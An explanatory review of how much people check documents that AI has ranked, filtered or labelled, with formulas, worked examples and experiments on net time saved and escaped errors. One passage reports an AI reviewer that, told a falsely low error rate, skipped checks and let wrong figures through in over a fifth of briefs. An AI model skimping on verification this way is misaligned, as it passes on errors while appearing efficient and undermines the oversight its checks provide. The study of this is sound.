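# How Much People Check AI-Sorted Documents, and What the Checking Does to the Time Saved

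## What it means to check AI-sorted documents, and how time saved is counted

A ministry official has 10,000 letters from the public about a planned law, and an AI system has sorted them by theme. Before a summary goes to the minister, the official has to decide how many of the letters a person should read, and how closely.

AI sorting means using AI to rank, filter, route or label documents. Medical researchers use it to find relevant studies among thousands of abstracts, lawyers to find evidence in a company's email, and governments to go through letters and records. They do this mostly to save time. The AI makes mistakes, so people check some of its output. Checking, or verification, means looking at a document, or at evidence from it, and deciding whether the AI's label or ranking is right. The gross time saving leaves out the time this takes, while the net time saving is what remains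 after setting up the system, checking its output and correcting it.

### Ranking, filtering and labelling

Labelling gives each document a category, such as housing or transport. Consult, the UK government's tool for public consultations, does this. A wrong label is fairly easy to spot, because anyone who opens the document can compare the label with the text. But someone who reads only the documents labelled housing will miss any housing document that the AI labelled transport.

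Filtering splits the documents into a kept pile, which the AI passes on to people, and a discarded pile, which it sets aside. An irrelevant document in the kept pile wastes a few seconds of a reader's time. A relevant document in the discarded pile is worse, because nobody will see it unless someone searches that pile. In legal discovery, where the parties to a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents, the discarded pile can run to hundreds of thousands of items. According to EDRM/Duke Law's *Technology Assisted Review (TAR) Guidelines* (2019), written by more than 50 practitioners, only the computer has reviewed the vast majority of that pile.

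Ranking puts documents in order of likely relevance and discards nothing. In practice, though, the reader stops somewhere, so the ranking filters out everything below that point. If the AI ranks a letter 300th instead of 30th, an official who reads the first 500 will still see it, but one who stops at 100 will miss it.

### How many documents people check, and how closely

The most cautious approach is to have people check every document. British government departments do this before they release records to the public archive, because a single missed passage can expose a private person or embarrass an ally. In *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review* (2020), McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis expected people to keep reading every such document for the foreseeable future. Under this approach, AI predictions can speed up the reading but cannot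 reduce the number of documents people read.

Lawyers in discovery typically read only the kept pile, and sometimes only part of it. The EDRM/Duke guidelines let the attorney decide whether to review all of the unread part of the kept pile, review some of it, or hand it over without review.

In a third arrangement, the AI scores its own confidence, and a person checks only the documents that score below a threshold. How much work this saves depends on how well the scores predict errors. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four AI models on six document tasks from financial services. Some were sorting tasks, such as matching names against a list or putting clients into regulatory categories, and others were extraction or summarising. When the AI gave no confidence score, a person had to review 100% of the output because there was no basis for skipping any of it. When the AI had to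 cite its sources and state its confidence, the figure fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within a 1% tolerance in 17 of 20 set-ups. On one task, summarising long filings, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance.

Sending the doubtful items to a person also helps only if the person decides them well. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were given 122 low-confidence items, 76 of which the AI got wrong. One form of help, showing people the AI's top two answers, raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the items the AI got right. On the items it got wrong, the gain was only 5.3 points, too small to tell from chance, and people who saw the AI's answers adopted the wrong ones more often than not.

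In a sample check, people look at a random part of the documents to estimate the error rate of the rest. This corrects almost nothing by itself. If the official opens 200 of the 10,000 letters and finds ten wrong labels, the estimate is 5%, or about 500 wrong labels, and about 490 remain after those ten are corrected. The estimate is useful only if someone does more when the result is bad. The last option is to check nothing.

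The check share is the fraction of AI-sorted documents that a person checks, and it can vary a great deal even for one tool. In *Artificial Intelligence Software to Accelerate Screening for Living Systematic Reviews*, research teams used a ranking program called LitQuest for seven reviews of the scientific literature and read from the top of the ranking until they met a stopping rule. On average they read 45% of the titles and abstracts. They read less than a quarter in the easiest case and everything in one review, because the program never reached its stopping point there.

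The check share doesn't measure how thorough the checks were. Two offices can both report that a person looked at every document, even if one spent three seconds on each and the other spent three minutes. Researchers therefore also record the seconds per item, the number of sources the checker opened and the number of corrections. McDonald and colleagues logged the time whenever a participant opened a document or saved a judgement. They also asked participants to highlight the sensitive passage before agreeing that a document was sensitive, which makes it harder to accept a prediction without checking it, although participants could still highlight one passage and ignore the next. Corrections are the hardest of these records to interpret, because a checker may change nothing either because the AI is excellent or because they aren't looking.

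### Counting the errors

Recall and precision are two standard measures. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the AI, or the whole process, finds. In an example from EDRM/Duke Law, a collection has 200,000 documents, of which 20,000 are relevant, and the lawyers want to find at least 16,000 of those, or 80%. Precision is the share of the documents kept that are relevant. If the AI had to keep 32,000 documents to find those 16,000, its precision would be 50%. A looser cut-off would raise recall and usually lower precision, so people would have more documents to read.

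The elusion rate is the share of discarded documents that were relevant. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, the documentation for a legal review program, lists it alongside recall and precision as a standard test of whether a review can stop. With 4,000 relevant documents among the 168,000 discarded ones, the elusion rate is only 2.4%, even though the process has missed one in five of all relevant documents. The rate is low here mainly because relevant documents were rare to begin with, so it should be reported with recall.

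Sampling adds uncertainty. ACEDS, an association of discovery specialists, gives a worked example in *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*. Lawyers have found 4,000 relevant documents and left 100,000 unread. They draw 383 of the unread documents at random and find five that are relevant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4% to 3%, so between 400 and 3,000 of the unread documents could be relevant, and recall could be anything from 57% to 91%. The calculation also assumes that the people reading the sample make no mistakes. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, also from ACEDS, notes that these readers can be biased if they know that every document in front of them has already been judged irrelevant.

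An escaped error is an AI error that is still there when someone uses the work. If the AI mislabels 500 letters and the official corrects 400 of them, 100 errors escape.

Over-reliance is narrower, and its definition is less settled. Researchers agree that it is something people do rather than feel. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish it from trust because a person may distrust a system and still go along with it to save time. Researchers disagree about what to count. The loose definition includes any acceptance of a wrong output. The strict definition, which applies here, also requires that the person would have judged correctly alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a scheme of this sort, which takes the person's own first answer and checks whether the AI's advice changed it.

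The choice of count changes the measured rate of over-reliance. Say the AI mislabels 100 letters. The official would have labelled 80 of them correctly without help, but corrects only 50 after seeing the AI's labels. The official over-relied on 50 letters out of 100 by the loose count, but on 30 out of 80 by the strict count, which leaves out the 20 letters the official would have got wrong anyway.

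To use the strict count, a researcher has to know what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer. Laboratories can record this by having people decide in steps. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used this design. Offices almost never work this way, so their files may contain errors that checking missed, but seldom the judgement the clerk would have made alone.

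### Counting the time

The accounting for the net saving is simple:

net saving = unaided time − (set-up + documents × check share × time per check + corrections)

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, adds up nearly the same parts for a single task: the time spent specifying it, waiting for the AI, checking the draft and fixing errors.

If a person needs 60 seconds to read and label each of the official's 10,000 letters unaided, the whole job takes 167 hours. Sixty seconds is a reasonable order of magnitude for short texts; Barragán, Ortiz Bonett and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Resources for the Screening of Titles and Abstracts*, note that a reviewer may spend more than that on one reference. Confirming or rejecting an existing label should be quicker, say 20 seconds. Leaving out set-up and corrections for the moment, we assume that 5% of the labels are wrong, that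 the official picks letters to check at random, and that checking a wrong label always catches the error.

| Letters checked | Checking time | Time saved | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 56 hours | 67% | 0 |
| 4,500 | 25 hours | 85% | 275 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 97% | 450 |
| 0 | 0 hours | 100% | 500 |

The time saved depends mainly on the check share. Time per check enters the formula in the same way, but it can vary less. An official who checks a tenth of the letters and spends the full 60 seconds on each still saves 90%. Checking every letter for 60 seconds saves nothing. To save 90% while checking every letter, the official would have to spend only six seconds on each, and it is doubtful whether anyone working at that speed is really checking.

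The other two terms are usually smaller. With ten hours of set-up and one minute per correction, the saving falls from 67% to 56% if the official checks everything, and from 97% to 90% if the official checks a tenth. Set-up time reduces the saving most on small jobs. For 1,000 letters, the same ten hours would leave almost no saving if the official checked everything.

It is not always clear which of these kinds of work published figures include. Abogunrin, Muir and colleagues (2025), in *How much can we save by applying artificial intelligence in evidence synthesis?*, collected 25 studies of AI in literature reviews. Their table lists a saving of 3.3 hours for one tool, tried on 487 records. According to a footnote, people needed two extra hours to cross-check the exclusions and settle unclear cases. If those two hours have not already been subtracted, the net saving was 1.3 hours.

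The time saved also depends on the baseline. Systematic reviews normally have two people screen every abstract independently, which doubles the hours needed without AI. Replacing one of them with an AI can halve the hours, even though a person still reads every abstract.

The formula doesn't count escaped errors, so the last row of the table looks best on time and worst on everything else. Lijo gives the example of two analysts who get the same AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. (The example is about AI-written text, but the same accounting applies to sorting.) One checks the draft, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other skims it and finishes in six, which saves 28 more minutes but leaves the two wrong figures in the brief that readers receive. How much checking is worth doing depends on the later consequences of such errors, but any description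 of what happened should at least report the time saved and the escaped errors together.

### What each kind of evidence can measure

Researchers can use theory to calculate how much a sensible person would check under given assumptions, but not to find out whether anyone does. In a controlled experiment they know the right answers, so they can measure time, thoroughness and missed errors together. Such experiments are less realistic, though. McDonald and colleagues used eight participants and a simulated classifier, and 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis used novices. Randomised experiments also yield only averages, so researchers cannot tell from them whether the AI saved time on any single document.

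Records from deployed systems can show what share of items people actually check and sometimes how many seconds they spend on each. They show which errors the checking missed only where someone audited the finished work. Surveys cover many more workplaces, but people are poor judges of how they spend their time. In a study of programmers by the evaluation group METR, which Lijo re-analysed, the developers' estimates of how much AI had sped them up were off by about 40 percentage points. Reported cases, such as a court filing that nobody checked, prove that something happens but don't show how often.

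Few studies record the share of documents people check, the time they spend and the errors together. Barragán and colleagues reviewed 174 publications on AI screening of abstracts. The most common method was to compare the AI's choices with people's past decisions, which gives recall but doesn't involve anyone checking the AI's work. Only 18 publications reported a measurement of time, and ten reported time saved. More of them, 28, reported "work saved over sampling", which counts the documents people can leave unread, not the minutes they spend. *Performance of Two AI Approaches in ASReview Compared With Manual Screening* reports all three for a review of dementia care. Both approaches cut the screening time and the number of records people had to read, but both missed some records that belonged in the final review.

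## The theory of how much checking is worth doing

Checking takes time now and prevents errors that would take up time later, so the right amount depends on how common the errors are, how hard they are to spot and how much damage they do. Lijo put these quantities into a model of one person checking AI-written drafts. The same formulas work for labels, which are simpler than drafts.

### The break-even cost of an error

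Lijo begins with two measurements. The first is the time saved, as a share of the time the work takes without AI. The second is excess escaped errors, the error rate in finished work done with AI minus the rate in work done without it. The subtraction accounts for the mistakes people make when working alone, and the figure can fall below zero if an AI catches some of them. An auditor has to examine both sets of work without knowing which was done with AI.

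An AI that saves time and adds no errors is worth using. If it saves time but adds errors, the answer depends on the price of an error. Lijo leaves that price to the user and calculates the point where the decision flips:

break-even cost = time saved per document ÷ extra escaped errors per document

A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks saves 600 minutes, or ten hours, for each extra error. It is worth using only if dealing with each of those errors takes less time than that.

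The official in the earlier example checked 1,000 of 10,000 letters, saved 161 hours and left 450 wrong labels. If the official would have mislabelled 200 letters working alone, using the AI added 250 errors. The time saved just offsets the harm if each added error is as bad as losing about 39 minutes of work. A wrong label that slightly distorts a chart of themes probably does less harm than that, while one that sends an urgent complaint to the wrong office probably does more.

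Few published studies report enough to calculate the break-even cost. Lijo calculated it for an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave business consultants an analysis problem, not a sorting task, chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and got the right answer 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. The break-even cost was about 47 minutes, only about nine minutes more than the task took without AI.

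### How long to look at each document

Suppose the AI's label is wrong with probability q, and a person checks it for V seconds. If the label is wrong, the chance of noticing in that time is

1 − exp(−V/k)

where k is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. With k = 10 seconds, a ten-second check finds 63% of the errors and a twenty-second check finds 86%. Each further second finds less than the one before. The formula comes from search theory, which B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s.

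Repairing an error costs R. Missing it costs c, which somebody pays later. In the first second of checking, the chance of finding an error is about q/k, and finding it saves c − R. That second is worth spending only if q(c − R)/k is greater than one, or in other words if q is above the threshold error rate:

threshold = k / (c − R)

Below the threshold, checking costs more than it saves. Above it, the person should keep checking until the share of documents with an undiscovered error has fallen to the threshold, which takes

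optimal checking time = k × ln(q / threshold)

In this example, the official has a better AI, which mislabels 2% of the letters. Finding an error takes 10 seconds on average, repairing it takes another 10, and labelling a letter by hand still takes 60. The table leaves out set-up time.

| Cost of an escaped error | Threshold error rate | Checking per letter | Time saved | Wrong labels left in 10,000 |
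|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.4% | none | 100% | 200 |
| 1 hour | 0.28% | 20 seconds | 67% | 28 |
| 10 hours | 0.028% | 43 seconds | 28% | 3 |

The rows differ only in how serious an error is, and that alone takes the official from checking nothing to spending most of the original minute on every letter. Checking time grows logarithmically, so once the official is checking at all, making errors ten times as serious adds only 23 seconds per letter. If an error is as bad as losing more than about 55 hours, the optimal check takes longer than labelling by hand, and the AI saves no time.

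In filtering, the error rate that justifies checking differs between the kept and discarded piles. A document wrongly kept usually wastes less time than finding and removing it would take, while one wrongly discarded may waste hours. The discarded pile can therefore warrant more checking even if its error rate is much lower.

So far the official has spent the same time on every letter. Koopman originally showed how to divide a search among several places, with the most time going to the places where the target is most likely to be. Confidence scores let the official divide checking time in the same way. Suppose the AI flags 1,000 letters as doubtful and 15% of their labels are wrong, while only 50 of the other 9,000 labels are wrong. The overall error rate is still 2%. If each missed error wastes an hour, the official should spend about 40 seconds on each doubtful letter and seven on each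 of the others. Total checking time falls from 55 hours to 28, with the same 28 errors left. This is the best argument for a confidence threshold, provided the scores are reliable.

### Better AI and misplaced trust

A better AI shortens the checking but doesn't at first reduce the number of errors that escape. If each escaped error wastes ten hours, cutting the AI's error rate from 2% to 0.2% cuts the official's checking time from 43 seconds to 20. Three wrong labels still get through, because the official stops checking when the remaining error rate reaches the same threshold as before. Once the AI's own error rate falls below that threshold, the official doesn't check at all, and every further improvement in the AI reduces the number of errors that escape.

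Making errors easier to spot helps sooner. If having the AI highlight the sentence behind each label halves k to five seconds, the optimal check falls from 43 seconds to 25, and half as many errors escape.

The official also has to know the AI's error rate. Suppose it is 2% but the official believes it is 0.2%, and each missed error wastes ten hours. The official checks each document for 20 seconds instead of 43 and finishes 64 hours sooner, but misses 28 wrong labels instead of three. The 25 extra errors waste 250 hours, for a net loss of 186 hours. A manager who looks only at the timesheet will think the official has become more productive.

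Lijo's general formula for the loss per document, when a person underestimates the AI's error rate by a factor of m, is k(m − 1 − ln m). The loss is larger for an underestimate than for an overestimate by the same factor. A tenfold underestimate leads to a loss of 6.7k per document, while a tenfold overestimate leads to a loss of 1.4k, which adds up to 39 hours over the official's 10,000 letters.

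### Where the model may fail

The formulas depend on several assumptions. Each document has at most one error that matters, repairs always work, and a correct label never looks wrong to the checker. The checker decides in advance how long to look, knows the error rate, and cares about later costs as much as about their own time.

Lijo relaxed some of these assumptions. With differently shaped detection curves, checking time no longer follows the logarithm of the error rate, and the escape rate varies as the AI changes. If the checker stops as soon as an error turns up, slightly more errors get through with a better AI. In one example, 0.60% escape when the AI is wrong 30% of the time, and 0.84% when it is wrong 2% of the time. Lijo proved that the result about misplaced trust holds for any detection curve, so a person who trusts the AI too much never takes longer and never lets fewer errors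 through.

The assumption that k stays fixed is more doubtful. People tend to miss things they rarely see, so k may rise as the AI improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) concludes that verifying output can cost more when the output is very accurate. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which employers have to pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as the AI gets better. If this effect is strong, the official with the 0.2% AI can't safely cut the check to 20 seconds.

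Checking may also take up more than the reviewer's own time. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team whose reviewers have other work waiting, so every check delays everything behind it. In the model, the threshold for reviewing a document rises as delays do more harm, and falls as missed errors do more harm or reviews become more effective. If two offices have the same AI and the same stakes, the busier one should therefore check less.

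Finally, an error can affect more than one document. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) looked at tasks of 8 to 16 steps, such as online shopping and image editing, in which an early mistake spoils the later steps. People who checked at points chosen by a model finished 13.5% sooner than people who checked only at the end. They finished about 29% sooner when the error came early, but took slightly longer when it came late. Letters are mostly independent of each other, but a badly defined category can make thousands of labels wrong at once, so it makes sense to check a few dozen letters before the AI sorts the rest.

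### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions using Claude as the checker. Claude received one-page briefs, each with nine figures from companies' financial filings, and could look up the true figures one at a time. Lijo told it to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs had an error.

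When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but it nearly always checked either every figure or none. At 2%, it made no lookups in three-quarters of the reviews. At 5%, it checked every figure in just over half of them, and from 10% upwards it did so in all of them. It checked only some of the figures in 4% of the reviews. Partial checks would have been useful, since a single lookup caught about a third of the errors in a separate trial.

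The second test was about misplaced trust. Lijo put errors into 30% of the drafts and told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Under the stated time values, it saved 21 minutes per draft but caused a later loss of 135 minutes. Also telling the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference, and 17.5% of the briefs still went out with an error. When the instructions gave the true rate, no errors got through.

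The experiment shows one AI model doing the arithmetic in its instructions, on errors that Lijo had planted, so it isn't evidence about people. Clerks have no list of prices for looking things up, and they get tired during the day. Only experiments that vary the stakes for human checkers can show whether clerks make this kind of calculation at all. The experiment is still relevant to offices that use one AI to check another, because a wrong error rate in the instructions could cause the second AI to stop checking.

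### What it takes to justify not checking

Below the threshold error rate, the best policy is not to check. But nobody knows the AI's error rate on a new kind of document until someone has audited a sample. If n audits in a row find no errors, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/n. To show that it is below the threshold therefore takes about

3 / threshold

clean audits. In Lijo's main example, an error takes five minutes to find, ten to repair and ten hours to put right if it escapes. The threshold is 0.85%, and the rule calls for 352 drafts, all checked and all correct.

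The number of letters the official must check without finding an error depends heavily on how much time an error would waste. The official needs 86 if an error wastes five minutes, but about 10,800 if it wastes ten hours, which is more letters than there are. If only this batch matters, roughly 6,300 would be enough, but checking them is still most of the work. A small sample can justify leaving the rest unread only when errors waste fairly little time.

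Even then, an AI accurate enough to go unchecked may fail the test. If its true error rate is 2% and the threshold is 3.4%, the chance that 86 letters in a row are all correct is only 18%. In practice the official would need a larger sample and would have to allow for a few errors in it. The same calculation applies when lawyers sample the discarded pile in an elusion test.

*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) treats the same problem more generally. It derives how many expert evaluations are enough for an organisation to release AI answers without human review, and a minimum that any method needs in the worst case.

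Counting errors can also show that checking isn't worthwhile. The AI that wrote the briefs in Lijo's experiment made no errors of its own in 140 drafts, which puts its error rate below 2.1%. Review would break even at an error rate of 4.5%, so 67 drafts without an error would have been enough to show that it wasn't worth doing.

### Why checking limits the speed-up

Where errors matter and nobody has done those audits, a person has to review everything, so the review time limits the speed-up no matter how good the AI is. If labelling a letter by hand takes 60 seconds and checking the AI's label takes 20, a fully checked process can be at most three times as fast.

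GDPval, OpenAI's collection of office tasks from 44 occupations, shows how large the effect can be, although the tasks involve producing things like spreadsheets and slide decks, not sorting, and the figures are for 2025 models. OpenAI announced that its models completed the tasks about 100 times faster than experts, but The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* pointed out that this counts only the time the model runs.

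Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, also calculated what happens when an expert reviews the result. An expert needs 404 minutes on average to do one of the 220 tasks they analysed, and 109 minutes to review someone else's attempt. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes, so it is 90 times as fast before review. But graders preferred its work to the human expert's only 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61% from scratch, the average task takes

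4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

which is 1.12 times as fast as working alone. If the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the figure rises to 1.39. The older GPT-4o was 327 times as fast as an expert before review. With one try and a redo, it made the expert slower, at 0.87 times the unaided speed.

It is pessimistic to assume that every losing draft must be redone from scratch. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review a set of GPT-5's losing drafts, the most common verdict was that the draft was acceptable but weaker than the human one. Only about 29% of the verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic". If only those drafts needed a full redo, the speed-up would be about 2.2. Lijo gives a range rather than a single estimate, from 1.12 to 3.56. The top figure, 404 / (4.5 + 109), assumes that no draft needs fixing.

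Newer models should get closer to the top of that range. GPT-5 is no longer near the front of *GDPval-AA v2.1*, a version of the benchmark run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, which Claude Opus 5.5 now leads. But even a perfect model that answered instantly would reach only 3.7 unless experts also reviewed faster.

These numbers may be too low, because the 109 minutes come from people grading a task for the first time, and reviewers would probably speed up with practice. They may also be too high, because the calculation includes no cost for serious mistakes and treats every review as perfect. Nobody measured how many errors were left after review.

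Sorting can avoid the limit because people don't have to check every document, but the extra saving is justified only to the extent that there are good reasons for leaving the rest unread.

### When someone else pays for the error

Lijo's checker counts the full loss from a missed error, even when someone else bears it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a worker chooses whether to do a task by hand or give it to an AI, and how carefully to check the AI's answer. The worker weighs their own effort against their own gains and losses, while the employer has more at stake and cares less about the worker's effort.

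With their default numbers, a worker can gain by handing a task to the AI while the employer loses, even though neither is careless or mistaken about the AI. The worker gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. If the worker can't spot AI errors, handing over the task lowers their expected benefit from success by 1.4 units (14 × 0.10), so they will do it whenever it saves more than 1.4 units of effort. If it saves two units, the worker comes out ahead by 0.6. The employer loses 2.6 units and values the saved effort at only 0.6, so it is two units worse off.

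A better AI can lower the success rate on a worker's tasks. If the AI's own success rate rises to 70%, a worker loses only 0.7 units by handing over the task. A worker who used to do the task by hand, and who would save one unit of effort by delegating it, now does so, and their success rate drops from 75% to 70%. Workers who are good at spotting errors don't have this problem, and AI can make them valuable even if they are slow. Huang and colleagues conclude that skill at checking matters more than skill at doing the task.

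They also find that a small improvement in the AI can move a worker abruptly from doing every task by hand to delegating all of them. This abruptness comes partly from how they set up the model, and the switch becomes gradual if heavy delegation carries an extra cost. When workers overestimate the AI, more of them delegate too much.

Huang and colleagues illustrated the model by fitting it to one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician got every finding right in 44.7% of cases when working alone and in 39.5% with the AI's output, but took about a third less time with the AI. The fitted model implies that the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors. The clinician was faster and less accurate with the AI, as the theory predicts, but one person's results can't confirm it.

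For the letters, the gap between private and public stakes could be very large. Suppose a wrong label wastes ten hours of the ministry's time, but only five minutes of that is the official's own. The official sensibly checks nothing, 200 wrong labels get through, and the ministry loses 2,000 hours. With optimal checking it would have lost 147 hours, counting both the checking and the few errors that still got through. Telling officials that the work is important won't change this much if other people still bear the consequences. Huang and colleagues suggest rewarding the checking itself where the employer can observe it, which in their model leads more workers to check.

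*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the pressure will grow, because computing power keeps making automation cheaper while verification still needs scarce experts and sometimes a long wait to see whether an answer was right. It also predicts that organisations will respond by using unverified output rather than slowing down.

### When checking makes things worse

Checkers sometimes overrule an AI that was correct. The models so far leave this out, because they assume a check can waste time but can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) built their approach around this possibility. They measure how often people reach the right answer at each level of AI confidence, and compare that with how often the AI would have been right alone. People should get only the cases at confidence levels where they are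 right more often than the AI.

They tested this on true-or-false statements based on Wikipedia, a task close to sorting, though each item is much shorter than a document. About 1,500 online participants, paid partly by accuracy, saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. When the AI was undecided, participants were right 62% of the time, clearly better than guessing. When it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. Participants spent about 40% less time on statements where the AI was certain than on those where it was undecided, but they still gave their own judgement too much weight.

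In a second round with new participants, Agarwal and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the work. The times are averages over all statements, including those no person saw.

| Who decides | Correct | Time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

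Showing people the AI's estimate on every statement saved only three or four seconds. Removing the statements the AI was confident about from their workload saved more than half the time and also raised accuracy. The AI alone would have scored about 73.3%, so the people did add some accuracy.

A revision from August 2026 adds GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, which gets 86.4% of the statements right on its own. Agarwal and colleagues predict that if people made every decision with its help, accuracy would fall to 83%. The best division of work between people and the AI would send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would beat the AI alone by 0.4 percentage points.

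This suggests something different from Lijo's model, in which higher stakes always justify at least as much checking. If people are more likely to introduce an error than to correct one when the AI is confident in a label, high stakes are a reason not to have them check it. But Agarwal and colleagues count all errors equally, and an office might accept several new errors to catch one disastrous mistake. Their participants were also amateurs, and an official who knows the subject may be better at judging when to overrule the AI.

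Two other models help explain why the results differ. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a person who combines their own information with the AI's perfectly always adds something, however good the AI gets. But a person who forgets that the AI has already used much of the same information counts it twice, and past some level of AI ability, the AI does better alone. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) focuses on effort. People who see the AI's advice first may gather less information of their own, and the model is about when this makes the final decision better or worse.

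Agarwal and colleagues predicted the GPT-5.6 figures by combining the new model's answers with the behaviour of people who had worked with GPT-4o in 2024. People who knew they were checking a much better AI might overrule it less often, or might stop reading the statements.

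## Experiments in which people check documents a machine has classified

The formulas depend on how long a check takes, which can only be found by measuring it. In the experiments closest to the official's task, people judged real documents with and without a machine's label while software timed them.

### How much time a label saves

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County handles up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt collection cases. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who never answered the claim, so there is usually no opposing lawyer to point out mistakes in the file. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes verifying more than a dozen legal requirements in each case. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the request. They found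 that 4% had defects that ruled out a judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% had errors that the company requesting the judgment should have corrected first.

They then built an AI assistant for this review and tested it with 66 law students. After an 80-minute training session, each student received 12 files averaging about 55 pages each and decided whether each file met seven requirements. One group had only the files and a checklist. The other also saw the assistant's recommendation on each requirement, with a short explanation and quotes linked to the pages they came from.

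Over 204 case reviews in each group, students with the assistant were about 94% accurate, compared with about 88% for those without it, a difference of 5.3 percentage points. They also spent 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less per requirement on average.

| Requirement | Time saved | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment is recent enough to sue | 34% | 78% | 88% | 87% |
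| Debtor's last known address | 31% | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 30% | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Valid sworn declaration | 30% | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 24% | 90% | 91% | 93% |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 18% | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 7% | 95% | 98% | 96% |

The last two time savings were too small to tell from chance.

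These figures imply that a student needed about 49 seconds per requirement without the assistant and 37 with it. For all seven requirements, that is 5.8 minutes per case without the assistant and 4.3 with it, so even the faster group took longer than the court's own attorneys do. A court that adopted the assistant might make fewer mistakes without saving any time. Worledge and colleagues allowed ten minutes per case because the students were new to the work. Under a four-minute limit, both groups might use all the time allowed, and the difference in speed would disappear.

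There is little evidence on serious errors. When a file had a defect that ruled out judgment, students rejected it in nine of 11 reviews with the assistant and eight of 11 without it. The assistant made a clearer difference when the company had asked for too much. Students caught 17 of 18 such requests with it and 11 of 18 without it. For two of the seven requirements, no file had a defect, so accuracy there measures only how often students raised a false alarm.

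McDonald and colleagues had earlier found a larger effect on speed with government records. Their eight participants, who knew about politics and freedom of information law but were not professional reviewers, looked for personal information and material that could damage international relations. Each participant read three batches of 20 documents, with five sensitive documents in each batch. One batch had no predictions, one had perfect predictions, and one had predictions about as accurate as classifiers of the time could make, which missed two of the five sensitive documents and wrongly flagged three harmless ones.

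Participants read 151 words per minute without predictions, 260 with middling predictions (72.2% faster), and 244 with perfect ones (61.6% faster). With middling predictions, a 500-word document took just under two minutes instead of just over three, a 42% cut in time.

Participants also became more accurate, but from a very low starting point. Without predictions, they recognised only a third of the sensitive documents and did no better overall than chance. They recognised 58% with the middling predictions and 85% with the perfect ones. These gains may not carry over to experts, who can do the task unaided. Each batch of documents came with only one kind of prediction, so differences between the batches could explain part of the improvement.

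### Showing where the evidence is

The time savings in the court experiment were largest where the student had to search. Finding the date of the last payment, the debtor's address, the balance or a valid declaration means looking through many pages for one fact. The assistant had already found the page, so the student only had to compare a quote with a claim. The savings were smaller for proof of the debtor's agreement, which is usually in one predictable place, and for the chain of owners, because the student still had to trace the debt through a series of sales even with the quotes in hand.

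This only works if the quotes are real. The assistant first retrieved the pages most likely to matter and had a language model, GPT-4.1, pick out the relevant passages. A program then searched the original file for each passage, replacing it with the exact wording if it found a match and discarding it if it didn't. The model then wrote its recommendation from the remaining passages. This process largely rules out invented quotes, but the model could still draw a wrong conclusion from a real one. A student who read only the cited passage would also miss any contradictory page elsewhere in the file.

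An older experiment suggests that pointing to the evidence helps more than summarising it. In *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), 206 law students read three legal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and answered questions about them. Students were randomly shown AI highlighting, a one-sentence AI summary, both or neither. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measurable loss of quality, while summaries made no difference. Students who had both were faster than those with neither, but slower than those with highlighting alone.

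The students answered questions about a document rather than checking a label. Nielsen and colleagues also used only complaints for which two lawyers had rated the AI's summary good enough to publish, so no student lost time to a bad summary. In a random sample of 100 complaints, 58 had summaries that met this standard.

The same highlighting had already helped two lawyers whose job was to check AI-written summaries, again a different task from checking labels. Nielsen and colleagues report that in that earlier study, by Norkute and colleagues, the lawyers' time per complaint fell from 148 seconds to 83. The highlighting shaded the words that had most influenced the AI's summary. A simpler version, which marked any words the summary shared with the complaint, saved no time.

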